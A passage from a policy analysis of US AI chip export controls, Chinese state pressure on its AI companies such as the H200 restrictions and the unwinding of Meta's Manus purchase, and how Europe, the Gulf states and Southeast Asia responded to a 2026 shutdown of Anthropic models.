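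The controls therefore explain part of a sevenfold difference, but the available figures don't show how much. The evidence is strongest for the restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment, since Huawei has the money and the customers to make many more chips than it does.

### What the gap between models can and can't show

The difference in computing power hasn't produced an equally large difference in the best models. Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI found a larger gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

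Neither the three-month gap nor the gap of six or seven months shows whether the controls have worked, because both comparisons are between open-weight and closed models, not between developers with and without enough chips. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, twice as far as Kimi. Amazon runs some of the world's largest data centres and faces no chip controls, so something other than access to chips must explain its position.

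There are several other reasons why a small gap could hide a large effect:

- **Leaks and old stock:** Chinese developers have used smuggled, rented and legally bought chips. DeepSeek's parent company had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Their models show what China can do under leaky controls, not without American chips.
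- **Distillation:** A developer that distills a better model can catch up with much less computing power than the original developer needed. This keeps the gap small as long as there is a leader to copy.
- **Unreleased models:** Both comparisons use public models. Anthropic has given some of its most capable models only to selected organisations, so the true American lead is probably larger.
- **Faster progress:** When models improve more quickly, three months covers a bigger difference in ability than it did a few years ago.

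A benchmark also measures one model answering a fixed set of questions. It doesn't measure how many people or automated agents a country can serve, which depends much more directly on its supply of chips. The controls could therefore lower China's best score only slightly while greatly limiting how widely its companies can use their models. Lin's complaint fits this pattern, since Alibaba could train strong models but had to use most of its computing power to serve customers.

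### Evidence that would settle more of the question

The best evidence on whether denial has slowed China's AI would come from a change in supply that affects some Chinese developers but not others. The 2025 halt to H20 sales was a poor test because it lasted only three months and smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips into China in that time.

The February 2027 deadline should be a better test of whether denial works. Developers that rent large amounts of computing power in Southeast Asia will lose it unless their suppliers get licences, while those with their own chips in China will keep theirs. If denial works, the renters should start to release models later, train smaller ones, raise prices or limit their users. If they keep pace with the others, either computing power matters less than supporters of the controls assume or the renters have found it somewhere else. Researchers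 could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the prices of smuggled chips rise and whether Chinese companies rent more computing power in the United States.

It would also help if Chinese developers published how much computing power they used to train each model, and if independent testers compared the models on problems too new to have been in their training data. A Chinese model that matched an American one on such problems, with a tenth of the computing power and no distillation, would be strong evidence that denial isn't holding back China's best models. That result wouldn't show whether China had enough chips to run the model for everyone who wanted it, so researchers would also need figures on prices, waiting times and the amount of text that Chinese services generate.

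## How does the Chinese government press its own AI companies?

Chinese officials tell AI companies which chips to buy, where to keep them and sometimes whether their staff may travel. They rarely publish these instructions, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The main exception is a one-sentence order from April 2026 that gave no reasons and made Meta give up Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company it had bought for $2 billion.

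| Measure | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services | Since August 2023 | Published rules |
| Advice to AI staff not to visit the United States | Early 2025 | Anonymous sources |
| Antitrust finding against Nvidia | September 2025 | Published statement |
| Ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres | Autumn 2025 | Anonymous sources |
| Block on H200 imports | January 2026 | Anonymous sources |
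| Order to unwind the Manus deal | April 2026 | Published order |
| Limited H200 approvals | July and August 2026 | Anonymous sources; a US official confirmed that few chips had arrived by July |
| Plan for AI legislation | November 2026 | Public statement |

### Blocking Nvidia's chips

Soon after the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, China's internet regulator publicly summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor". The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers to put tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials effectively blocked H20 sales from about August, according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had also told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D,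 another chip Nvidia had made for China.

Officials changed their instructions on the H200 several times in January 2026, according to a week of press reports summarized in The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). First, they told technology companies to pause their orders and considered requiring H200 buyers to also buy a set share of domestic chips. A day later, Bloomberg reported that officials would soon approve commercial purchases but bar the chip from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. By 13 January, they were telling some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

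Customs authorities told their agents that same week that the H200 could not enter China. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One of Reuters' sources called this "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and didn't define "necessary". The sources couldn't tell whether the aim was to protect Chinese chipmakers or to gain leverage in talks with the United States.

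The Decoder suggests that the vagueness was deliberate, because it let officials loosen the limits if Chinese models fell too far behind. It also made planning difficult for developers, who can't design a training run around chips that might not count as "necessary".

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in all. Buyers often order more than they need when they expect a shortage, and Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, so the real demand was probably lower. It was still far above what Chinese officials later allowed.

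### The first deliveries

In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could soon buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs, as Feng reported in *Game-changer?* (2026). Analysts described this as a compromise that would ease a shortage of training chips while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that month that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler was defending the licences to sceptical lawmakers, so he had a reason to stress how little had shipped, but the anonymous accounts from China match his.

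The first sizeable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Performing 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the old AI Diffusion Rule, would take about four months with 10,000 H200s running at full speed and 12 days with 100,000.

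Chinese companies need approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, for every purchase of licensed chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Officials want companies to keep most of these chips outside the mainland and have pointed them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. Tom's Hardware doubts that Hong Kong has enough electricity to run the chips.

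This condition makes sense if the aim is to reserve mainland data centres for Chinese chips. A developer could still use its H200s over a network, but companies building on the mainland would have to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier. Since November, however, the US government has also restricted data centres abroad that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so Chinese developers have trouble renting Nvidia chips abroad as well as importing them.

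Over the whole quarter, Nvidia sold China the equivalent of about 80,000 H200s, several times the August deliveries. Either Chinese officials approved many more purchases in the autumn or a large share of the chips went to Hong Kong.

It isn't clear that Chinese pressure caused Nvidia to stop shipping chips to China in November. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the managers who replaced Jensen Huang as noticeably more cautious about China. They took over during an American smuggling investigation, which seems a more likely reason for the halt than anything Chinese officials did that month.

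### Domestic chips for state-funded data centres

Officials have more control over data centres that the state helps to pay for. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing anonymous sources, that new projects with any state money had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

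Such a rule could cover a large part of the market, because local governments have subsidised many of China's AI data centres. It still lets private companies buy foreign chips with their own money if they get import approval.

The Financial Times reported that month that some local governments were also rewarding data centres that used Chinese chips by cutting their electricity bills by up to half, after technology companies complained that these chips needed more power. The subsidy moves part of the cost from the developer to the taxpayer, but it doesn't help with unreliable software or lost time.

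The government puts similar pressure on chip manufacturers. They must show that at least half the equipment in a new plant comes from Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report cited by The Decoder.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 to worldwide attention. According to the Financial Times, officials then encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to its office, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

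The Financial Times's sources blamed these problems for delaying R2, which DeepSeek had planned to launch in May 2025. They also said that labelling the training data had taken longer than expected. DeepSeek never publicly promised a date, so nobody outside the company can work out how many months the switch delayed the model.

The technical part of the account is plausible. One faulty chip or link can interrupt a whole training run, but if a machine fails during inference, the operator can send the request to another one. Huawei's weaker links and less mature software therefore cause more problems in training than in inference.

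Training on Chinese chips is possible, though. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which the US government put on its Entity List in 2019, says it has trained large models entirely on domestic hardware. iFlytek had years to adapt and little choice, whereas DeepSeek was trying to switch while racing to release its next model, with working Nvidia chips already available.

### Who gains from forced buying, and who pays

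Forced buying gives Chinese chipmakers users as well as revenue they can spend on better designs. Nvidia's software is good partly because so many engineers have used it, reported its faults and written tools for it. No Chinese developer wants to find Huawei's faults first, since its competitors would benefit from the fixes while it fell behind. If the government makes all of them switch, they share that burden.

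Developers lose time and performance. They need more chips for the same work, and their engineers spend months rewriting software instead of improving models. A chip seller may recover its losses over ten years, but a developer can lose its customers to a rival if its model comes out six months late.

Forced buying also does little to increase supply at the moment, because Huawei has enough customers but too little memory. The government can still argue that guaranteed demand will encourage investment in Chinese memory and factories, but developers have to manage for years before those factories open.

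Officials have been stricter about inference than about training, probably because Chinese chips are good enough to run many finished models, while frontier training still depends on Nvidia. Approving a few H200s for companies that can show a need keeps the best developers competitive and leaves the rest of the market to Huawei. It also gives officials great influence over which developers succeed.

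### How American controls strengthen the case

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before October 2022, but the American controls made this policy easier to defend inside China. Chinese developers had already lost their H20 supply once because of a decision in Washington, and then Nvidia stopped shipping the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the halt raised doubts about the entire licensing arrangement.

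American officials have also given the Chinese government arguments for discouraging purchases of American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to the Financial Times, some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and regulators began discouraging H20 purchases soon afterwards.

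The location checks in the Chip Security Act would help the US government find smuggled chips. But a Chinese regulator can present any tracking function as a security risk, which makes legal sales harder to defend in China.

By rationing imports, Chinese officials can also limit the dependence on American technology that Huang predicts, and Huawei keeps most of its protected market.

### Nvidia under pressure from two governments

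In 2020 China's market regulator let Nvidia buy Mellanox, which made data-centre networking equipment, on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Two years later the US government began restricting those supplies, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell its best chips to Chinese customers but not to American ones.

The regulator opened an antitrust investigation in December 2024. In September 2025, during US-China trade talks in Madrid, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law and the terms of the 2020 approval. It didn't publish the evidence or identify the conduct it objected to, so outsiders can't tell whether the export controls led to the finding. If they did, Nvidia could obey both governments only by stopping sales of advanced chips to everyone.

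The timing suggests that the case against Nvidia was also useful for bargaining. On 1 November 2025 the White House announced that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. Nvidia would then benefit from a deal between governments, as it did when the Trump administration let it sell the H20 again.

Meanwhile, Chinese officials were discouraging domestic companies from buying Nvidia's chips. This policy and the antitrust case make more sense together if the government wanted leverage over Nvidia and a larger market for Huawei than if it brought the case to secure supplies.

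### Unwinding Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding without step-by-step instructions. Its founders started its parent company, Butterfly Effect, in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 they moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and laid off employees in China. Meta bought Manus that December.

China's Commerce Ministry announced an assessment of Meta's acquisition of Manus on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March, the authorities barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, as The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports. On 27 April, the NDRC's security-review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to reverse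 it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) repeats the official wording, which mentions only "laws and regulations".

The office relied on rules from 2021 that let it review foreign investments affecting national security, including deals that nobody reported to it. This was the first time it had used them to unwind a completed deal, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The law firm explains why officials probably chose these rules:

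- Export controls on technology and limits on data transfers could have covered parts of the deal, but neither lets regulators reverse a change of ownership.
- A merger review could have reversed it, but would have taken longer and required evidence of harm to competition and published reasons.

Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* points out that, on paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The order refers to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, which O'Melveny reads as a way to reach the Chinese technology and people behind the Singaporean owner. The travel ban on the founders gave officials more direct pressure, because people in China can't ignore a Chinese order, wherever their company is registered.

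Reversing the deal took months. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since Meta took over (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*).

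The NDRC denied that it was closing the country to foreign money. Its spokesman, Li Chao, said, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment" (Deng, *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*). Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, argued that AI companies could still expand abroad. Both statements may be accurate, since selling a minority stake is different from selling a whole company to Meta. But the order gave no reasons, so founders can't tell from it which deals are allowed.

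IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* quotes Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, as concluding that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Securities regulators were also tightening the rules for Chinese businesses that list through offshore holding companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). The government may keep more technology in China this way, but it also gives ambitious founders a reason to start their companies elsewhere.

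### Travel limits

Officials have also discouraged travel by AI staff who, unlike the Manus founders, were not involved in an open investigation. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer use their passports freely. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

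Limits on foreign travel may protect a company's technical secrets, but they also keep its researchers away from foreign conferences, partners and investors. They could also make recruitment harder, because Chinese engineers working abroad may hesitate to take a job that makes it difficult to leave China again.

### Rules on releasing models

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot or similar AI service that could influence public opinion. The service must also follow political content rules. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

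These rules don't cover research or services that aren't offered to the public in mainland China. They therefore give officials little formal power to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights for foreign users, though an informal request might be enough. There is little evidence of direct limits on sharing Chinese frontier models. Li's *AI's new gatekeepers* (2026) describes both the American and Chinese governments as tightening their control over such models.

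New legislation could reach further. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC said that China would speed up work on AI laws and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could apply during training and internal testing, before a developer offers anything to the public. They might also give companies written requirements, which would be better than instructions given in a meeting.

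### What a company can refuse, say publicly or take to court

| Part of independence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost military work | Content rules for public services; a legal duty to assist state intelligence work |
| Release dates | Testing is voluntary, but one export-control letter took two models offline | Assessment and registration before a public launch |
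| Customers | Export licences, military exclusions and official lists of early users | Access to the mainland public depends on registration |
| Computing suppliers | Mostly the company's choice, with tariffs on some chips | Case-by-case import approval and pressure to buy Chinese chips |
| Staffing | Export rules can restrict foreign employees | Reported travel limits on Chinese employees |
| Public statements | Open criticism, with some risk of retaliation | Open criticism of the government is rare |

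The Chinese government presses its AI developers hardest over their choice of computing suppliers, where American developers have kept most of their freedom. Its reported limits on staff affect citizens who want to go abroad, whereas American export rules mainly affect foreigners working for a developer.

AI companies find it harder to refuse government demands in China than in the United States. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese developer would have little legal basis for a limit on surveillance like the one Anthropic kept in its Pentagon contract. Chinese companies still have some influence, since officials allowed some H200 purchases after months of strong demand, though any bargaining took place in private and the chip shortage alone may have persuaded officials.

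Companies can also face punishment when their leaders speak out. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020, and days later the authorities stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group. Judge Lin found that American officials had also punished Anthropic for its public statements, but the company continued to make them.

China and the United States differ most in the legal recourse they give companies. China's Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final, which left Meta and Manus without an ordinary appeal. The United States can also unwind foreign takeovers on security grounds, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit held that the company must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it.

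American export-control letters, which are not subject to ordinary court review, come closer to the Chinese model. But Anthropic could object publicly to the June letter, and a customer could sue over it. A Chinese developer told not to buy an H200 may have no document to challenge.

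## How do allies and foreign customers respond?

Foreign politicians reacted to the June 2026 shutdown with alarm and called for less dependence on American AI, but their governments' spending has changed much less. Europe's largest project to reduce that dependence is a plan to build seven large data centres, which will run mainly on chips from American companies. Developers use Chinese models far more than they did a year ago, but that shift began before the shutdown, and low prices probably explain much of it.

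### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in 2019 and called its use weaponized interdependence. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a new member gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

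One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Using a hub this way gives other countries a reason to build an alternative. Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians talked of disconnecting its banks, but it still has far fewer users than SWIFT.

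The AI industry has several such hubs. Dubach, a blogger who applied the theory to the June shutdown, puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at around 70% and Nvidia's share of AI-chip revenue at 80–90%.

Foreign customers depend on chips and models in different ways. Chips they already own keep working after the seller's government turns hostile, so an export ban hurts them gradually, as they need more chips. But hardly any other suppliers can offer equally good ones. Access to a model over the internet can end within hours, as it did in June, but customers can often switch to another developer's model within days. The panopticon effect is stronger for models because customers send their documents and questions to the developer's servers.

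An open-weight model protects a customer from a sudden cut-off, but not from a shortage of chips to run it on.

### What foreign politicians said

Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, objected to building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

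Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option."

Most of these people already wanted their countries to depend less on American technology, and politicians risk little by making a statement. Still, the shutdown gave them a much better example than they had before. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that everybody knew about the dependence but had "never quite felt" it. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that the United States had shown allies it could use AI access as a foreign-policy lever, with immediate effect and without leaving them any meaningful recourse.

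### What they bought and used

The clearest changes in government purchasing came before the shutdown. The European Parliament had replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had begun moving public bodies off Microsoft products. The European Commission published its "technological sovereignty" package on 3 June, nine days before the letter to Anthropic.

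That package would require European-made software and hardware for critical public contracts, according to The National's *Making our own choices* (2026). But Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would be subject to a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would be open to all suppliers. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and blamed pressure from Washington.

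Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, had the most to gain from the shutdown. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had warned a year earlier about American firms "having the keys", and The Next Web reports that customers could now treat his warning as a reason to buy from Mistral. But Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* estimates that Mistral was earning $400 million a year in January 2026, when Anthropic was earning about 35 times as much. Even if Mistral had doubled its sales by taking customers from Anthropic, Anthropic would have lost only about 3% of its revenue.

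The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between many companies' models. Its customers used 127 trillion tokens in the week of 7–13 September, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models accounted for 61.2 trillion (48%) and American models for 21.8 trillion (17%). By the week ending 22 November, the Chinese share had reached 53%, based on figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

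However, Chinese models' lead in September was their 20th weekly lead in a row, so they had moved ahead by about the end of April, some six weeks before the shutdown. Open-weight models from all countries had passed half of OpenRouter's tokens in February, up from about a fifth in early 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：开发者转向中国开放模型，OpenAI和Anthropic面临分流压力* (2026). The shutdown therefore can't have started the shift, though it may have encouraged it.

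Token counts also exaggerate American companies' losses, because Chinese models are cheaper and developers use them for bulk work. Spending is a better measure. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网, three Chinese developers received 34% of spending on coding models in the week of 9 November, up from about 4% in early December 2025. That is a large change for one year, though it covers only coding on one service.

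OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because they chose a service built for switching between models. Its figures also leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The totals combine usage by American and foreign developers, so they don't show what allies did. The whole market is also growing extremely fast, and American models gained a great deal of business even as they lost share. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025, and American models alone processed four times that much in one week of September 2026.

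### Europe's seven gigafactories

The EU invited bids on 30 July 2026 to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", which are data centres rather than factories. The headline cost is about €30 billion, of which the EU and its member states would provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion.

Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the number of chips at each site, and CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* gives the maximum EU funding.

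| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Advanced AI chips per site | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | €400 million | €800 million |
| Total EU money | €2 billion | €3 billion |

Member states are expected to match the EU's €5 billion. But the EU has firmly committed only the €1 billion for phase one, which is shared across all seven sites. The rest depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states haven't yet agreed on.

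The public money will buy computing time, so operators will have a large customer from the start. EuroHPC JU, the EU body running the competition, expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to open within 18 months, in the second half of 2028 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Private investors still have to believe that enough paying customers will come. Cytera (2026), in *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, warns that without those customers, a subsidised cluster would just be an expensive way to buy American chips and software.

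### From 5% to 15% of the world's computing power

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026) reports that a group including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September. The target isn't EU policy yet. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that the Commission will review Snabe's recommendations.

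In EconoTimes' *Europe Accounts for Barely 5% of What Is Available, Pothier Says* (2026), Fabrice Pothier, head of the consultancy Rasmussen Global, puts Europe's current share of the world's computing capacity at barely 5%. Tripling that share would be much harder than tripling capacity, because everyone else is building too. If the world's capacity grew tenfold by 2030, Europe's would have to grow thirtyfold.

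The gigafactories would supply only a small part of this. At the minimum sizes, the seven sites would hold 600,000 chips. If each chip were as powerful as Nvidia's B200, together they would equal about 1.5 million H100s, or 7.5% of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But the sites won't open until 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity has been doubling every nine months. If that continues, capacity will be 16 times larger by the end of 2028, and the seven sites will account for about 0.5% of it. Even with chips five times as powerful as a B200, their share would be less than 3%.

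Europe would therefore need private companies to build most of the new capacity. High electricity prices are a serious obstacle, since power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). The companies most able to pay are American cloud providers, but a data centre run by one of them in Frankfurt would count towards the 15% without making Europe much more independent.

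### American chips in European data centres

Cytera writes that processors for the gigafactories can come only from American firms such as Nvidia and AMD, which have them made mainly in Taiwan and South Korea. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders get the companies' hardware. In *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026), a Commission official puts Europe's dependence on foreign AI chips and systems at about 100%.

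Ceccarelli also describes the EU's programme for European alternatives. Chip designers will compete on a common set of tests, the best will develop complete racks of equipment, and data-centre operators will buy a few pilot systems. The EU expects to spend about €140 million on the programme over 42 months, a small fraction of the public money planned for the gigafactories. The projects start in early 2027, so the pilots should finish around the middle of 2030, well after the first gigafactories open.

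Europe has also accepted American conditions on the chips it buys. In an August 2025 trade statement, the EU said it would buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt security standards to prevent "technology leakage to destinations of concern" (Bermingham, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* points out that the statement creates no binding mechanism for the purchases and does not guarantee supply.

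Buying American chips is still safer than relying on a model run from the United States. A future American government could block further chip sales to Europe, but it couldn't easily switch off the chips already there. A European operator could run an open-weight model on them throughout a dispute.

Cytera thinks Europe should aim to be hard for others to do without, rather than self-sufficient. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines already gives Europe this power, but the company makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, so a European threat to withhold the machines would invite American retaliation. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could also host computing power for American developers, which are short of it. Anthropic, for example, agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from its competitor xAI. A developer that needed European data centres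 would have a reason to argue against cutting Europe off.

### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money and cheap energy, and they have mostly tried to secure American chips by accepting American conditions with few objections. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

During President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own.

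The licences came more slowly and in smaller numbers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Approving chips in instalments keeps American leverage, because a buyer that breaks the conditions can lose the next instalment. American companies will also run most of the Abu Dhabi campus, so the US government can reach much of the campus's computing power through them.

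The Gulf states get some independence in return. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published open-weight models since 2023, and more chips at home would let the UAE train better ones. It could then keep using those models if Washington cut off access to American ones, though it would still need American permission to expand.

### Southeast Asian hosts

Malaysia and Singapore have a harder problem, because their data centres are filled with American chips and many of their largest tenants are Chinese.

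Singapore and Malaysia have both tried to reassure Washington. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country. Malaysia had also shown some interest in an alternative to American chips that May, when a deputy minister announced a national AI system running on 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the statement the next day.

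Despite this cooperation, the licence requirement in the November 2026 rule applies to them. The rule exempts American companies, which puts local cloud providers at a disadvantage. These providers now have the strongest reason to buy from Huawei, but Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. For the next few years, local providers will probably have to give up Chinese customers, seek licences or sell to an American company.

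### The American programme to export complete AI systems

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. Exporters must still comply with existing export controls.

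The programme suits a country that lacks the staff or money to assemble an AI system itself. It also serves the US aim of spreading American technology abroad. Pax Silica, an alliance on chip supply chains, serves the same aim. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the UK, Israel and, since February 2026, India.

A complete package also lets the US government cut off a customer in several ways, by restricting new chips, cloud access or the model. The June order made this risk more obvious, since Anthropic's customers lost the models without having done anything wrong. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at Wharton, told Nolan that unilateral control could bring short-term leverage but lead allies to depend less on American AI in the long run.

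The US government could make the programme more attractive by promising notice and a transition period before any cut-off, except in an emergency. A cautious buyer could instead accept the chips but insist on running an open-weight model on its own premises. The programme would still sell American hardware, but the US government would lose its fastest way to apply pressure.

### Why the dependence may last

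Most foreign buyers had no equally good non-American substitute for Fable 5. AI Frontiers argued a week after the shutdown that the short-term damage to Europe was limited, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and about as capable. This was true, but GPT-5.5 is also American, so switching to it made a European company safer from a dispute between Washington and Anthropic but not from one between Washington and Europe.

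Chinese open-weight models are a few months behind the leading models, but they are much cheaper and good enough for many tasks. They are least adequate in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have a better model. A European government may also hesitate to run a power grid on Chinese software, even if it has downloaded and inspected that software.

Europe would have to spend far more to match the leading US models. AI Frontiers notes that Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, nearly four times the whole gigafactory plan, and that its models still fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In its June report, as quoted by McNeil, the Commission predicts that European businesses and public authorities "will continue to rely on US AI providers".

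Wachter questions whether Europe needs to match the most advanced AI models. If the difference is a few percentage points, smaller models that run in modest data centres may be better value. Her argument works for routine office tasks but is weaker for finding software flaws, where a small advantage can decide who finds a flaw first.

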